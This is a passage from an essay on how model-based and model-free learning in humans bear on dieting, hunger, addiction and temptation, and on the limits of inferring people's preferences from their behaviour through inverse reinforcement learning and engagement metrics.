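stakes × (average reward from planning − average reward from stored values) > cost of planning

Suppose planning earns 0.4 more points per choice but takes effort equivalent to losing 1 point. At normal stakes, planning isn't worth the effort. If every reward is five times as large, the gain is 2 points and planning is worth it.

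The original two-step task can't test this properly, because planning earns nothing extra in it. The researchers used a version in which each round starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to the first planet and the other to the second, and the rewards on the planets drift. A planner who has just found treasure on the first planet will pick the right ship from either pair. A model-free learner has learned only about the ship they took, which doesn't help when the other pair comes up. In this version, people who planned more earned more. The correlation was 0.55 among 184 people, compared with a non-significant 0.10 among 197 people who played the original.

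The experimenters then announced before each round whether its rewards would be normal or five times as large. People planned more when the stakes were high. In the original task, where planning earned people nothing extra, higher stakes made no difference, so people weren't just trying harder whenever more money was involved. Kool and colleagues point out that a rule based on uncertainty can't explain this result, because multiplying the rewards doesn't make either system's predictions more accurate.

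People also seem to learn when planning is useful without being told. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) gave 140 students the version with two pairs of ships. For the first 125 rounds, one group usually saw the same pair from one round to the next, so repeating a successful choice worked well. For the other group, the pair usually changed, which made planning more useful. Both groups then played 125 rounds in which the pairs repeated half the time. In these later rounds, the average planning weight, w, was 0.79 in the group used to alternation and 0.67 in the group used to repetition.

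That difference is moderate (0.4 standard deviations) and appeared only in the fitted model. The researchers had also predicted a difference in how often people repeated their choices after good and bad outcomes, but did not find one. The group used to repetition was also more inclined to pick the same ship again regardless of reward, so part of what it learned may have been just a habit of repeating choices. Held and colleagues suggest that shops could encourage healthier choices by moving products around. Their experiment was very different from shopping in a supermarket, but the idea fits the evidence that repetition in a stable setting builds habits.

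A rule for choosing between the two systems saves no effort if a person must deliberate each time about whether to deliberate. Kool and colleagues therefore propose that a model-free process learns from experience how much reward each system has brought, minus the effort it required.

For a dieter, this brings back the problem of delay. Suppose that on evenings when she thinks about the cake, she goes to bed without it, gaining nothing and losing 0.5 to effort. On evenings when she doesn't think, she eats it and gets an immediate +4. Unless the learner connects the later harm with her failure to plan, it will learn that planning about cake is a waste of effort, however great the harm. No experiment has tested this, but it follows from the proposal if the benefits of planning arrive late enough.

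### What the rules predict for a tired or hungry dieter

| What changes | If the less uncertain estimate wins | If planning has to repay its effort |
|---|---|---|
| She is tired | Less planning, if tiredness causes more errors in the search | Less planning, if tiredness makes it more costly |
| She is hungry | No change, unless hunger disturbs the search | More planning about how to get food |
| She learns that the stakes are higher | No change | More planning, if planning has paid off before |
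| She is in an unfamiliar kitchen | More planning | More planning, if her stored values earn little there |

The row on tiredness doesn't distinguish between the rules, because either can explain why a tired person plans less. In the numerical example, raising the planner's uncertainty from 0.3 to 0.8 per step would let the stored value control her choice even one step from the outcome. Subtracting 3 points for planning instead of 1 would stop her planning even at the higher stakes. Both rules also fit the earlier experiment, in which a second task made people more model-free, and the later finding that practice removes this effect.

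If hunger doubles the value of all food, it quadruples the variance of both systems' estimates, so the rule that favors the less uncertain system still picks the same one. Under the cost-benefit rule, hunger makes a good choice worth more, which gives a hungry person more reason to plan. She might use that planning to get the tempting food, for example by working out which shop still sells cake at nine. Neither rule by itself implies the popular idea that hunger stops people from planning.

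### Hunger in the two-step task

van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar (2021), in *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action*, tested 32 healthy people of normal weight twice, about a week apart. They came once after fasting for 14 hours and once after a full breakfast, in varying order. Each time they played 201 rounds of the original two-step task for a penny a point.

A win raised the chance that people would repeat their first choice next time by about five percentage points more when they were hungry than when they were full. The measure of planning didn't change reliably, though the data are compatible with anything from a four-point fall to a five-point rise. People also won about seven more points when hungry, which counts against the idea that they were just distracted.

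In the fitted model, stored values changed faster after each outcome when people were hungry. Hunger did not reliably change the separate weights for planned and stored values, so hungry people seem to have learned faster rather than shifted control to the model-free system. Neither rule for sharing control describes this change. Collins's experiments suggest that a stronger influence of the latest outcome could also come from short-term memory rather than stored values. Van Swieten and colleagues add that hungry people may have paid less attention to the instructions, which could make them look more model-free.

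The players were also winning money, with no food to resist. If hunger speeds up learning about food in the same way, the woman would learn faster from the taste of the cake than from the heartburn, because she is hungry at the first bite and full when the heartburn starts.

Hunger could make someone eat cake without changing the balance between the model-free and model-based systems. Van Swieten and colleagues cite earlier evidence that hungry people discount delayed rewards more steeply, including rewards other than food. A hungry person who gave delayed consequences less weight would plan just as much and still choose the cake.

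### Desires in daily life

In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026) measured planning in the laboratory and then followed people through an ordinary week. The 236 participants were aged 18 to 45, and none had a current eating disorder. A phone prompted them eight times a day to report whether they had felt a desire in the past hour, whether it conflicted with a personal goal, and whether they had acted on it.

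The 13,190 responses included desires of every kind, and the analysis didn't treat food separately. People reported a desire at about 72% of prompts. About 40% of those desires conflicted with a goal, and people acted on 56% of the conflicting ones. The study counts each of these as a failure of self-control, which is a little harsh, because someone can notice that dessert conflicts with her diet and decide that it is worth eating anyway.

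People were more likely to act on strong desires and less likely to act on desires that conflicted strongly with a goal. Part of the effect of strength comes from the scoring, because the analysis included prompts at which people reported no desire and scored both strength and action as zero.

The planning weight didn't predict whether people gave in. Dück and colleagues also recorded electrical brain activity during the two-step task. They measured how much the brain's response to an outcome depended on the combination of prediction error and transition type, because this dependence suggests that a person is using the task's structure. They measured it about 0.3 seconds after the outcome and again slightly later. Neither measure on its own predicted whether people gave in.

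The earlier measure did predict acting on desires in combination with two personality traits, compulsiveness and impulsivity. Among people with few compulsive tendencies, those with a stronger planning signal acted on their desires less. Among highly compulsive people, those with a stronger signal gave in more. But among highly impulsive people, a stronger signal went with giving in less, however compulsive they were.

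Dück and colleagues suggest that planning makes compulsive people more aware of their conflicts without helping them to act on that awareness. Compulsive people did report more desires and more conflicts. Even so, there are good reasons to doubt the interactions:

- Their p-values were 0.033 and 0.037, in a model that tested several such combinations.
- A standard measure of fit that penalises complexity was slightly worse with the interactions than without them.
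- They did not hold up when the researchers looked only at desires that conflicted with a goal, where self-control matters most.
- The planning weight showed no such pattern.

The main result is that there was no simple link between planning and diet. Measurement error is a less likely explanation here than in most studies, because each person played 500 rounds instead of the usual 200. However, as explained earlier, a high planning weight in a game whose rounds last seconds doesn't show that a person foresees delayed harms.

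### Planning with an intention to serve

Someone who plans well but doesn't want to eat less has no reason to leave the cake alone. Ebrahimi, Musial and colleagues (2025) took this role of motivation into account in *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of 67 people with alcohol use disorder who were not seeking treatment.

The participants played the two-step task in a scanner and then reported their drinking by phone for up to a year. Every eight days they also said whether they intended to drink less than usual, intended to drink no more than usual, or had no particular intention, so the researchers could compare each person's drinking with and without the intention to cut down.

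People with a higher planning weight were more successful at drinking less when they intended to. They didn't form this intention more often, their disorder was no milder, and they drank about as much as the others when they had no particular intention. In weeks when people intended to drink less, the model's estimate was 2.5 grams of alcohol a day for the person with the highest planning weight and 8.4 for the person with the lowest. A small beer contains about 10 grams. The difference came mainly from more days without alcohol rather than smaller amounts on drinking days. It remained when the researchers controlled for reasoning, working memory and mental speed.

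This seems to be the best evidence so far that the planning weight is related to behaviour outside the laboratory. It may also explain the null result in Dresden, where people reported whether a desire conflicted with a goal but not what they had resolved to do about it that week. The study is small, though, and can't show that planning caused the success. A stronger planning signal in the hippocampus was associated with keeping to the intention, as expected, but a stronger one in the ventral striatum was, puzzlingly, associated with drinking more. Ebrahimi and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the ventral striatum result.

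Nobody in the study was dieting. If the result also holds for dieters, planning ability should help the woman in weeks when she has decided to eat less cake, and should make little difference in other weeks.

### How dieters weigh taste and health

Other experiments study food choices without trying to separate planned from stored values. In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System* (2009), Hare, Camerer and Rangel scanned dieters' brains while they made real decisions about what to eat. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, tracked how much people wanted each food. This activity reflected both taste and health in dieters with good self-control, but only taste in the others. When people used self-control, activity rose in an area further to the side of the prefrontal cortex, and it correlated with activity in the ventromedial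 region.

These results fit a single estimate of value to which health contributes more in some people than in others. They look less like two systems with conflicting estimates. The dieters who chose badly may have known which foods were healthy, but that knowledge had no visible effect on their estimate of value.

People may choose tempting foods partly because they process taste sooner than healthfulness. In *Dietary Self-Control Is Related to the Speed With Which Attributes of Healthfulness and Tastiness Are Processed* (2015), Sullivan, Hutcherson and colleagues tracked people's computer mouse movements as they chose between foods. On average, taste began to influence the movements about 195 milliseconds before health did. Differences in this timing explained 13% to 39% of the variation in self-control between people.

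A small calculation shows how such a short lead can decide the choice. Suppose the taste of cake adds 1 point to a running total every 100 milliseconds, while health subtracts 1.5 points over the same interval but starts 195 milliseconds later. If the woman decides when the total reaches plus or minus 1.5, she chooses cake after 150 milliseconds, before health has any effect. If she gives taste and health the same weights but waits for plus or minus 3, the total rises only to 1.95 before health starts to lower it, and she declines the cake after about 1.2 seconds.

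On this account, making her wait a moment should help, even if she learns nothing new. Waiting should also help a planner that searches step by step, because the search reaches the taste before the health effects. The experiment can't show whether people searched a chain of consequences or just recalled how healthy each food was.

### Obesity, binge eating and anorexia

In a 2015 study by Valerie Voon and colleagues, which van Swieten and colleagues describe, obese people with an eating disorder were more model-free in the two-step task, but obese people without one were not. Model-free learning therefore seems to be linked to disordered eating rather than to weight. If relying on stored values made people eat too much, obese people in general should look more model-free, not only those with an eating disorder. A comparison of groups can't show whether the learning pattern or the disorder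 came first, and the disorder may have changed how people learn or how well they concentrate on a game.

The result also fits what the two-step task measures. Someone can become obese through hundreds of small, well-planned meals that contain a little too much. A binge is more plausibly a case of eating that is not controlled by a person's plans, though that doesn't establish that stored values drive it.

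Anorexia nervosa suggests that hunger does not always defeat planning, since people with the disorder keep refusing food when they are dangerously underweight. Van Swieten and colleagues cite evidence that cognitive control, the ability to direct one's own thoughts and actions, is stronger than usual in anorexia and weaker in binge eating disorder. They therefore expect that hunger may affect people with these disorders differently from the healthy people they tested.

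However, a person with anorexia may start refusing food to reach a goal and, after hundreds of refusals, continue out of habit. What looks like extreme self-control could then come from the repetition process described earlier, which strengthens a refusal as readily as an indulgence. Knowing whether someone refuses food or binges is therefore not enough to tell whether they are planning. To test whether a refusal is habitual, one would have to change what it leads to, or how much the person wants that outcome, and see whether the refusal continues.

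### Other reasons for eating the cake

The woman's lapse might have little to do with the balance between two learners. A long-standing alternative explanation is that people discount the future hyperbolically. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for noisy simulation, amount ÷ (1 + k × delay), but here k measures impatience. Suppose that, before discounting, cake at nine is worth 4 and a good night's sleep four hours later is worth 6. With k = 0.25 per hour, the sleep is worth only 3 at nine o'clock, so she eats the cake. Twelve hours earlier, the cake was worth 1 and the sleep 1.2, so she sincerely meant to abstain. With a constant discount factor, her preference would not change because the ratio between the two values would stay the same.

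Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, argues that this curve is inborn, since it appears in animals and young children as well as adults. He also thinks appetite can't fully explain temptation, because people procrastinate and make impatient choices about money months away, with nothing to arouse them. He acknowledges that constant discounting better fits the financial choices of about half of adults, but suggests that these people have learned to compensate.

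They might do so through what Ainslie calls resolve, in which a person treats tonight's choice as a test case for many later ones. In the example, cake is worth 1 point more than sleep tonight, but sleep is worth slightly more on every later evening. If the woman believes that tonight's choice decides her choices for the coming week, the later gains add up to about 0.6 and she still eats, but if she believes it decides them for the coming month, the gains add up to slightly more than 1 and she abstains. Ainslie contrasts resolve with suppression, which means keeping one's attention off the cake or refusing to reconsider. In a reply to Ainslie, Adam Bulley and Daniel Schacter object that resolve is hard to test, because someone might refuse a chocolate just because she foresees the harm it does, without predicting anything about her own later choices.

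With these numbers, hyperbolic discounting predicts that the woman will change her mind at five in the afternoon, four hours before the cake, wherever she is. In *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (2014), Giles Story and colleagues found that steep discounting of money is associated with several unhealthy behaviours. But the discount curve leaves out the cues and bodily changes that, as noted earlier, often lead people to break a resolution. If at half past eight she still means to skip the cake, but she gives in when she opens the kitchen door, the passing of time is a poor explanation.

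A Pavlovian response would explain the kitchen door better. *When will's wont wants wanting* (Dayan, 2021) describes such responses as actions that evolution has specified in advance, such as approaching food. An animal doesn't have to learn these actions, which nearly always work, but it also takes them when they don't. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams reported that pigeons kept pecking a lit key that signalled grain even though each peck cancelled the grain, whereas a learner that stored the value of pecking should have stopped.

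Stored values can also depend on the sight of cake, so a lapse at the kitchen door doesn't by itself show that the response is Pavlovian. The pigeon experiment separates the two explanations because it penalizes approaching the food immediately. Keeping the cake out of sight would help in either case. Dayan makes the same point about committing oneself in advance, which removes the need to resist. He also sees suppression as an internal action that a person can learn and perhaps turn into a habit, like any other action.

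An even simpler explanation is that hunger makes cake more rewarding. According to van Swieten and colleagues, the hormone ghrelin, which rises with hunger, activates dopamine neurons in the midbrain, and leptin, which signals stored fat, inhibits them. A planner would account for the higher reward immediately, and so would a learner that stores separate values for hungry and full states. This explanation predicts that a large dinner would protect her, and that hunger would make an apple more attractive to her too. It doesn't easily explain why people eat cake after a large dinner.

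Finally, she may have planned carefully and prefer the cake because, although she values her health, one slice tastes very good and does very little harm. In that case, she would probably choose the cake even if she had to order it in advance, at breakfast.

| Why she eats the cake | When she would choose it | What would stop her |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value or repetition habit | In the usual place at the usual time | A different routine or kitchen |
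| Hyperbolic discounting | Once it is close enough in time | A binding decision made that morning |
| Pavlovian response | When she sees or smells it | Putting it out of sight |
| Hunger | Whenever she has not eaten | A filling dinner |
| A planner that prefers cake | At any time, including in advance | News that it does more harm than she thought |

The phone study can't distinguish between these explanations, because under all of them people would act on strong desires more often than on weak ones. It would help to ask the same people in the morning what they would like to have done by bedtime. If most of them said they would like to have eaten the cake, much of that 56% would not be failure. If most said they would not, knowing when they changed their minds, and whether they had seen any cake by then, would help narrow down the cause.

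## What the two-system account implies for modelling human reward

If a woman says at breakfast that she wants to skip the cake and later eats it, someone designing a diet app has to decide whether her words or her actions show what she wants. Economists have traditionally inferred what people want from what they do. The two-system account makes that risky, because several different quantities, all called "wanting", may affect what she does.

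### Four meanings of "what she wants"

Three of these are already familiar: her reward signal, her stored value for eating cake, and the value her planner assigns to each outcome it predicts. The fourth is the set of goals she endorses on reflection, such as staying healthy into old age.

Heroin is a clear example of how the value a person has learned to assign to an action can differ from what they endorse. The essay *Human preferences as RL critic values* proposes that people's preferences come largely from a "critic", the part of a reinforcement learner that estimates future reward. A reader objected that heroin would strongly excite a person's reward system, yet it would be wrong to say that the person prefers heroin. Someone who has never tried heroin has no stored value for injecting it, but their planner predicts withdrawal and misery, and they endorse staying away. If they became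 addicted, the stored value would rise steeply, perhaps without any change in what they endorse.

The essay's reply was that the critic is still involved, because it rates the withdrawal that the person foresees. If that is right, stored values and the planner's ratings could come from the same part of the brain and still conflict, because one would be for the injection and the other for what it leads to.

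### Valuing an outcome she has never experienced

A planner needs a value for each predicted outcome, but the woman has never had diabetes. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes points out that a learner like this can't test an imagined outcome on its reward system. It has to estimate the reward from past experience, and the estimate can be wrong, as when someone expects to be bored by a film the second time but enjoys it more.

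She may generalise from outcomes she knows. The critic essay suggests that people can attach value to an abstract idea such as freedom. It cites an experiment in which monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to the prospect of finding out early how much water was coming, although knowing didn't change the amount. According to the essay, nobody has direct data on abstract ideas. It also notes that if imagining freedom were as rewarding as getting it, people would just imagine it. The critic would have to learn to tell a daydream from a plan that is likely to work.

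A person's bodily state can also determine the value of an outcome. In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Beren Millidge discusses an experiment with animals that had only ever found very salty water unpleasant. When they were deprived of salt for the first time, the animals sought it out at once. A single stored value for the water can't explain this, because it would still have been negative.

Millidge proposes that the brain stores a separate value for each kind of reward and weights these values by current need. Suppose an animal has learned that salt water brings 3 units of salt and 2 units of nasty taste. When the animal has plenty of salt, the salt gets a weight of 0 and the water is worth −2. When it is short of salt, the weight rises to 1 and the water is worth +1, even if the animal hasn't drunk it again. The weighted sum is exact only while the animal's later behaviour stays the same,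 because each stored value is specific to that behaviour.

Byrnes's explanation is similar. The brain learns to predict, for example, that a plan will lead to eating salt, and older regions that monitor the body then determine how desirable that is at that moment. Both explanations separate what the animal has learned about salt from how much it needs salt now. A commenter attributed the result to model-based imagining of how the salt would feel, but Millidge thinks a model-free mechanism is more likely, since insects, which have no cortex, can also change their goals as their needs change. He accepts that the experiment is consistent with either view.

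None of this gives the woman a value for diabetes. Her body can detect a shortage of salt but not an illness twenty years away. She might build a value from things she has felt, such as needles and tiredness, or adopt one from her doctor and family.

### Drives, culture and words

How much people adopt from others in this way is disputed. In 2023 Millidge proposed a broad theory of human values, which he called speculative. In his account, a model-free system in the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, learns from basic rewards such as food. People in rich countries meet most of their basic needs easily, so these rewards give them little guidance about the rest of life. They rely instead on ideas of what one *should* do, absorbed mainly through language and culture.

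Such an idea could affect behaviour in two ways. A person could use it to plan, by working out what a healthy eater would do tonight. Or the cortex could attach reward to the idea, so that ordinary reinforcement would gradually strengthen behaviour that fits it. On this theory, the woman could value healthy eating before she had felt any benefit from it, because everyone around her praises it. Her values would also often conflict, because the ideas in a culture need not be consistent with one another or with her hunger.

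Byrnes replied that he regards the whole brain as a model-based system and sees no special role for words. People can easily value one meaning of an ambiguous word and not the other, and they sometimes struggle to put their values into words. He also thinks impressing one's friends is as basic a reward as eating when hungry.

Jan Kulveit, another commenter, argued that older drives, such as status-seeking, stay active in people who are warm and well fed. He was also more suspicious of what people say about their values. The part of the mind that talks may mostly keep track of social norms and of ideas that happen to spread well. Someone who inferred the woman's values from her words might learn what her society approves of and miss much of what matters to her.

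Part of this dispute is only about terms, as Byrnes concluded when he and Millidge compared definitions. Millidge calls a system model-based if it chooses by simulating what will happen step by step, while Byrnes uses the word for any learner whose choices draw on a learned model of the world. Millidge also explained that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general, which language helps to shape. He agreed that status is directly rewarding.

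They still disagree about how much the basic drives guide a comfortable person, and Kulveit's doubt about spoken values doesn't depend on anyone's definitions. The experiments described so far don't settle either question. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues showed that a short explanation can greatly improve planning, but the explanation taught players what led to what, and they already wanted the coins.

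### Working backwards from choices

Reward inference means estimating what someone wants from what they do. In its formal version, inverse reinforcement learning, an observer knows which actions are available and what they lead to, and looks for rewards that would explain the person's choices. The observer also has to assume something about how the person turns rewards into choices. A common assumption is that people are noisy planners, who usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. For a choice between snacking and abstaining, with abstaining worth 0, the usual rule (called softmax) is:

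probability of snacking = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × worth of the snack))

Here β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. If someone snacks on 70% of evenings and the observer assumes that β is 1, the observer will infer that the snack is worth +0.85 to that person. If the observer also knows that the snack brings a pleasure of +2 at once and a harm ten steps later, and assumes a discount factor of 0.99, they will infer that the person rates the harm at only −1.27.

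But the person may rate the harm at −3, as in the earlier example, and choose using a mixture of the two systems. Her stored value for the snack is +2, because the harm has never affected it, and her planned value is −0.71. With a planning weight of 0.42, the mixture also comes to about +0.85, and she snacks on 70% of evenings. She might instead be a pure planner who rates the harm at −3 and has a discount factor of 0.91. Or she might have a discount factor of 0.99 and a search that has an 8% chance of stopping at each step. All four explanations fit the data equally well, and recording more evenings of the same kind won't distinguish them.

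An observer who can change what she knows is in a better position. The next table gives the share of evenings on which she would snack after hearing and believing a piece of news, but before eating the snack again.

| Explanation of the 70% | The harm is twice as bad | The snack has lost its taste | The harm comes after five steps instead of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| She rates the harm at only −1.27 | 42% | 24% | 69% |
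| She discounts steeply (0.91 per step) | 42% | 24% | 54% |
| Her search often stops early | 42% | 24% | 54% |
| She mixes stored and planned values | 42% | 50% | 69% |

The most obvious test, telling a person that the harm is worse than she thought, can't distinguish the four cases. In each, the harm takes 1.15 off a pleasure of 2, and doubling the harm doubles that amount. So if a health warning makes someone eat less, we can't conclude that she has no stored value favouring eating.

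Telling her that the snack has lost its taste reveals a stored value, because the +2 from past evenings still affects her choice until she tries the snack again. Devaluation experiments with rats use the same logic. Changing the delay distinguishes steep discounting from a lack of concern about the harm. None of the three tests distinguishes steep discounting from a search that stops early, though showing her the whole chain of consequences on one screen might.

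### What behaviour alone cannot settle

The observer in this example considered only four sensible explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that restriction. Their observer has to find both a set of rewards and a decision rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The rule includes all of the person's biases and habits. (They call it a "planner", but it is much broader than the planner in the two-system account.)

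"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proved that any behaviour is compatible with any rewards. The proof takes one line, because there is always a decision rule that ignores the rewards and produces exactly the observed behaviour. This allows some absurd explanations of the woman's behaviour. She may want nothing and simply behave as she does. She may want, at every moment, only to do exactly what she is doing, so that she never makes a mistake. Or she may want the exact opposite of what she does and always pick the worst option.

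Scientists usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't work here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The absurd explanations are among the simplest, because each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart that is about as simple, in which every reward has the opposite sign and the person tries to get as little reward as possible.

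They argue less formally that a sensible explanation must be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe each bias in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to include that difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, so more data about behaviour can't help the observer work out what the person wants. The observer also needs "normative assumptions" about what a person could reasonably want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

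Evidence for two systems can rule out many decision rules. A devaluation test or a brain recording, for example, might show that the woman has a stored value of +2 for the snack but calculates a value of −0.71 when she plans. It still wouldn't establish that the −0.71 is what she wants and the +2 is a mistake, because that is a normative assumption.

### When the observer's model is slightly wrong

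In practice, observers usually make simple assumptions, and Steinhardt and Evans describe how these can mislead them. If someone walks to a café and finds it closed, an observer who assumes that people know everything relevant may conclude that the person wanted a walk.

They also simulated two observers trying to work out how much a woman called Alice cares about finishing a paper. The work has a cost of 1, and she has nine days but puts it off until the last one. The first observer assumes that Alice is rational apart from some random noise, and after six days is almost sure that finishing matters less to her than avoiding the work. When she finishes on the last day, this observer's estimate only returns to roughly where it started. The second observer allows for the possibility that Alice discounts hyperbolically, and never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

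Long plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. An observer who concludes that she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. An observer who understands the goal but makes a few small errors about how she pursues it could easily be less accurate. Similarly, if an app recorded a dieter turning down dessert every evening until her summer holiday, it could predict those refusals well by modelling her as someone who dislikes dessert.

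Steinhardt and Evans add that companies mostly have short records of many people and rarely follow one person for long, especially offline. A supermarket has a record of the woman buying the cake, but not of her blood test ten years later.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that for the standard models of choice, even a tiny error about a person's discount factor or about what her actions lead to can result in a very wrong estimate of her rewards.

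An example shows why an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can matter so much. Suppose a person has a discount factor of 0.99, and we add two rewards to her evening: +990 when she eats the snack and −1,000 one step later. When she chooses, the later reward is worth −990 to her, so the two cancel and her behaviour doesn't change. An observer therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether the extra rewards are there. But if the observer includes them when advising someone with a discount factor of 0.98, the later reward is worth only −980. The extra rewards then make the snack seem better by 10, which is far more than the 0.71 at stake.

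It is implausible that a snack is worth +990 followed by −1,000, and an observer who considers only modest rewards would avoid this particular error. The theorems describe the worst case, not the typical one. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which wrong models of human choice did produce large errors in the inferred rewards, but better models reduced them.

They extended the work to people who don't discount at a constant rate in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024). In their example, a person can buy a gym membership at a cost of 1, then exercise at a cost of 16, and then enjoy a benefit of 30. She discounts hyperbolically, dividing each amount by 1 plus the number of steps until it arrives. At the start, the whole plan is worth:

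−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

Once she has the membership, exercising is worth:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

Her behavior depends on how she deals with this change of mind. If she sticks to her first plan, she buys the membership and exercises. If she doesn't foresee the change, she buys the membership and then goes home. If she does foresee it, she never buys the membership, and an observer might think she has no interest in fitness. Her rewards and discounting are the same in all three cases.

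Skalse and Abate proved that an observer, even with unlimited data, can't in general work out from such a person's behaviour what she would do if she discounted at a constant rate. This applies in nearly every environment where actions make a difference. It also applies to a person who counts everything up to a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything after that. In the snack example, if her search always stops at step nine, an observer can't tell from her choices how much she minds a harm at step ten.

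### Chips, salad and scrolling

Online platforms infer what people want on a very large scale, often from how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right.

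In their mathematical model, each user has an impulsive system (system 1) and a forward-looking one (system 2). The impulsive system only reacts to the item on the screen and learns nothing, so it isn't a model-free learner. If an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the forward-looking system decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how long the impulsive system is likely to keep the user there.

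Suppose each item is worth 2 to the forward-looking system while the user's interest lasts, and the time spent on it is worth 1 elsewhere. After each item there is an 80% chance that the interest continues, so it lasts for five items on average, for a net gain of 5. The user then loses 1 in time for every further item viewed on impulse. If each item has a probability p of triggering the impulse, the user views p ÷ (1 − p) extra items on average.

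| Chance that an item triggers the impulse | Average items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | +1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As a platform makes its content more compulsive, people stay longer, until they suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only compulsiveness changes, viewing time is highest at the point where the user's net benefit reaches zero. The platform could also double the average visit from five items to ten by making the content interesting for longer. With a 90% chance of continued interest and no impulsive viewing, the user's net benefit would be +10. The platform can't tell from visit length alone whether it has made its content more compulsive or kept it interesting for longer.

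In this model the platform's only goal is to make people happy, so the harm comes entirely from treating viewing time as a measure of what they want. In one version, more compulsive content is also more enjoyable, and viewing time and benefit rise together up to a point, so the model doesn't imply that compulsive content is always bad.

The argument is theoretical, though Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and some were happier. These results fit the model, but they would also occur if people overestimated how much they would enjoy being online.

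In the model, coming back the next day is a sign of real benefit, because only the forward-looking system opens the app. The evidence on repetition is a reason to doubt this for real people. Someone who has opened the same app on the same bus every morning for two years may be doing it out of habit, and then frequent visits are as ambiguous a sign of benefit as long ones.

### Testing, asking and allowing for habit

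An observer can detect a stored value by changing what a person knows and watching what she does, as the example with the tasteless snack showed. This would be hard outside the laboratory, because the observer has to be sure that the person believed the news and has to measure her choices before she tries the product again. With real people, the difference between 24% and 50% would also be much less clear, because researchers struggle to induce habits in the laboratory and to measure one person's planning weight.

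Asking people is easier, and it is the only one of these methods that can cover harms that come too late to affect anyone's choices. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a platform could learn a good deal about its content by combining even a small amount of such information with a model of how its users behave. But people's answers are an imperfect measure of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions. If Kulveit is right, people's answers will also lean towards what their society approves of, and most people know which answers about diet are approved of.

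An observer can also build habits into the model of choice. In the example, a planned value of −0.71 plus a habit bonus of 1.56 gives the same +0.85 and 70%. To separate the two numbers, the observer needs to know how often the person has snacked before and to see her in situations where she has no habit yet.

People seem to make some allowance for habit when they judge each other. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 people a map on which a commuter took the shortest route home, either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened, and participants predicted which way the commuter would go. After two trips, 94% predicted the shortcut, and after eight, 86% did. The experimenters then said the commuter had taken the old route anyway and asked why. Habit or routine came up in 43% of the explanations after two trips and 57% after eight.

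The change from 94% to 86% may not reflect beliefs about habit, since people who see someone take a route eight times may conclude that the person likes it. The same ambiguity affects the algorithm. So in a second experiment the researchers asked 51 people directly how likely a habit was to make the commuter miss the shortcut. The estimates rose with the number of trips, but they were still below one half after 20 trips and levelled off at around one half.

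These estimates may be too low. Gershman and colleagues cite a study in which most people who had followed a route through a virtual maze nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that later opened. Even so, people have an advantage over an algorithm based on noisy planning. Such an algorithm can explain the commuter's missed shortcut only as chance or a preference for a longer trip, while most people would assume that he wasn't thinking.

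### Is the planner's rating the true preference?

Setting aside the woman's habits and stored values and calling what is left her real preference means making a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Kleinberg and colleagues make this assumption openly by treating the forward-looking system's preferences as the "actual" ones. That is reasonable for their purpose, but there are good reasons not to do it automatically.

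A planner can be wrong about what an outcome will be like. Suppose a man plans to go running because he expects to enjoy it, although he has hated each of his last forty runs. His stored value for running reflects those forty runs, while his planner's prediction may still be based on something he read in a magazine. That makes the stored value the better guide to what he will enjoy. The planner can also stop its search too early or rely on a false belief about what causes what.

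Rewards can also shape the goals that people endorse. Byrnes describes a person who intends to learn Swahili but never does, because the thought of studying is rewarding and the studying isn't. He suspects that our desires about which desires to have come disproportionately from wanting social status. Millidge notes that many people say they would like instinct and habit to influence them less. Kulveit doubts that this means much, and guesses that many people would be happier if they were more spontaneous. Anorexia also shows that a person can firmly control her eating without pursuing her own good.

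The stored value can't be the true preference either, at least where late harms matter, because it may leave them out completely. A natural compromise is to ask what the person would choose if she had accurate information and time to think. This deals with false beliefs and shallow search, and it seems to be the best standard available, but it won't always give one answer. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument about it.

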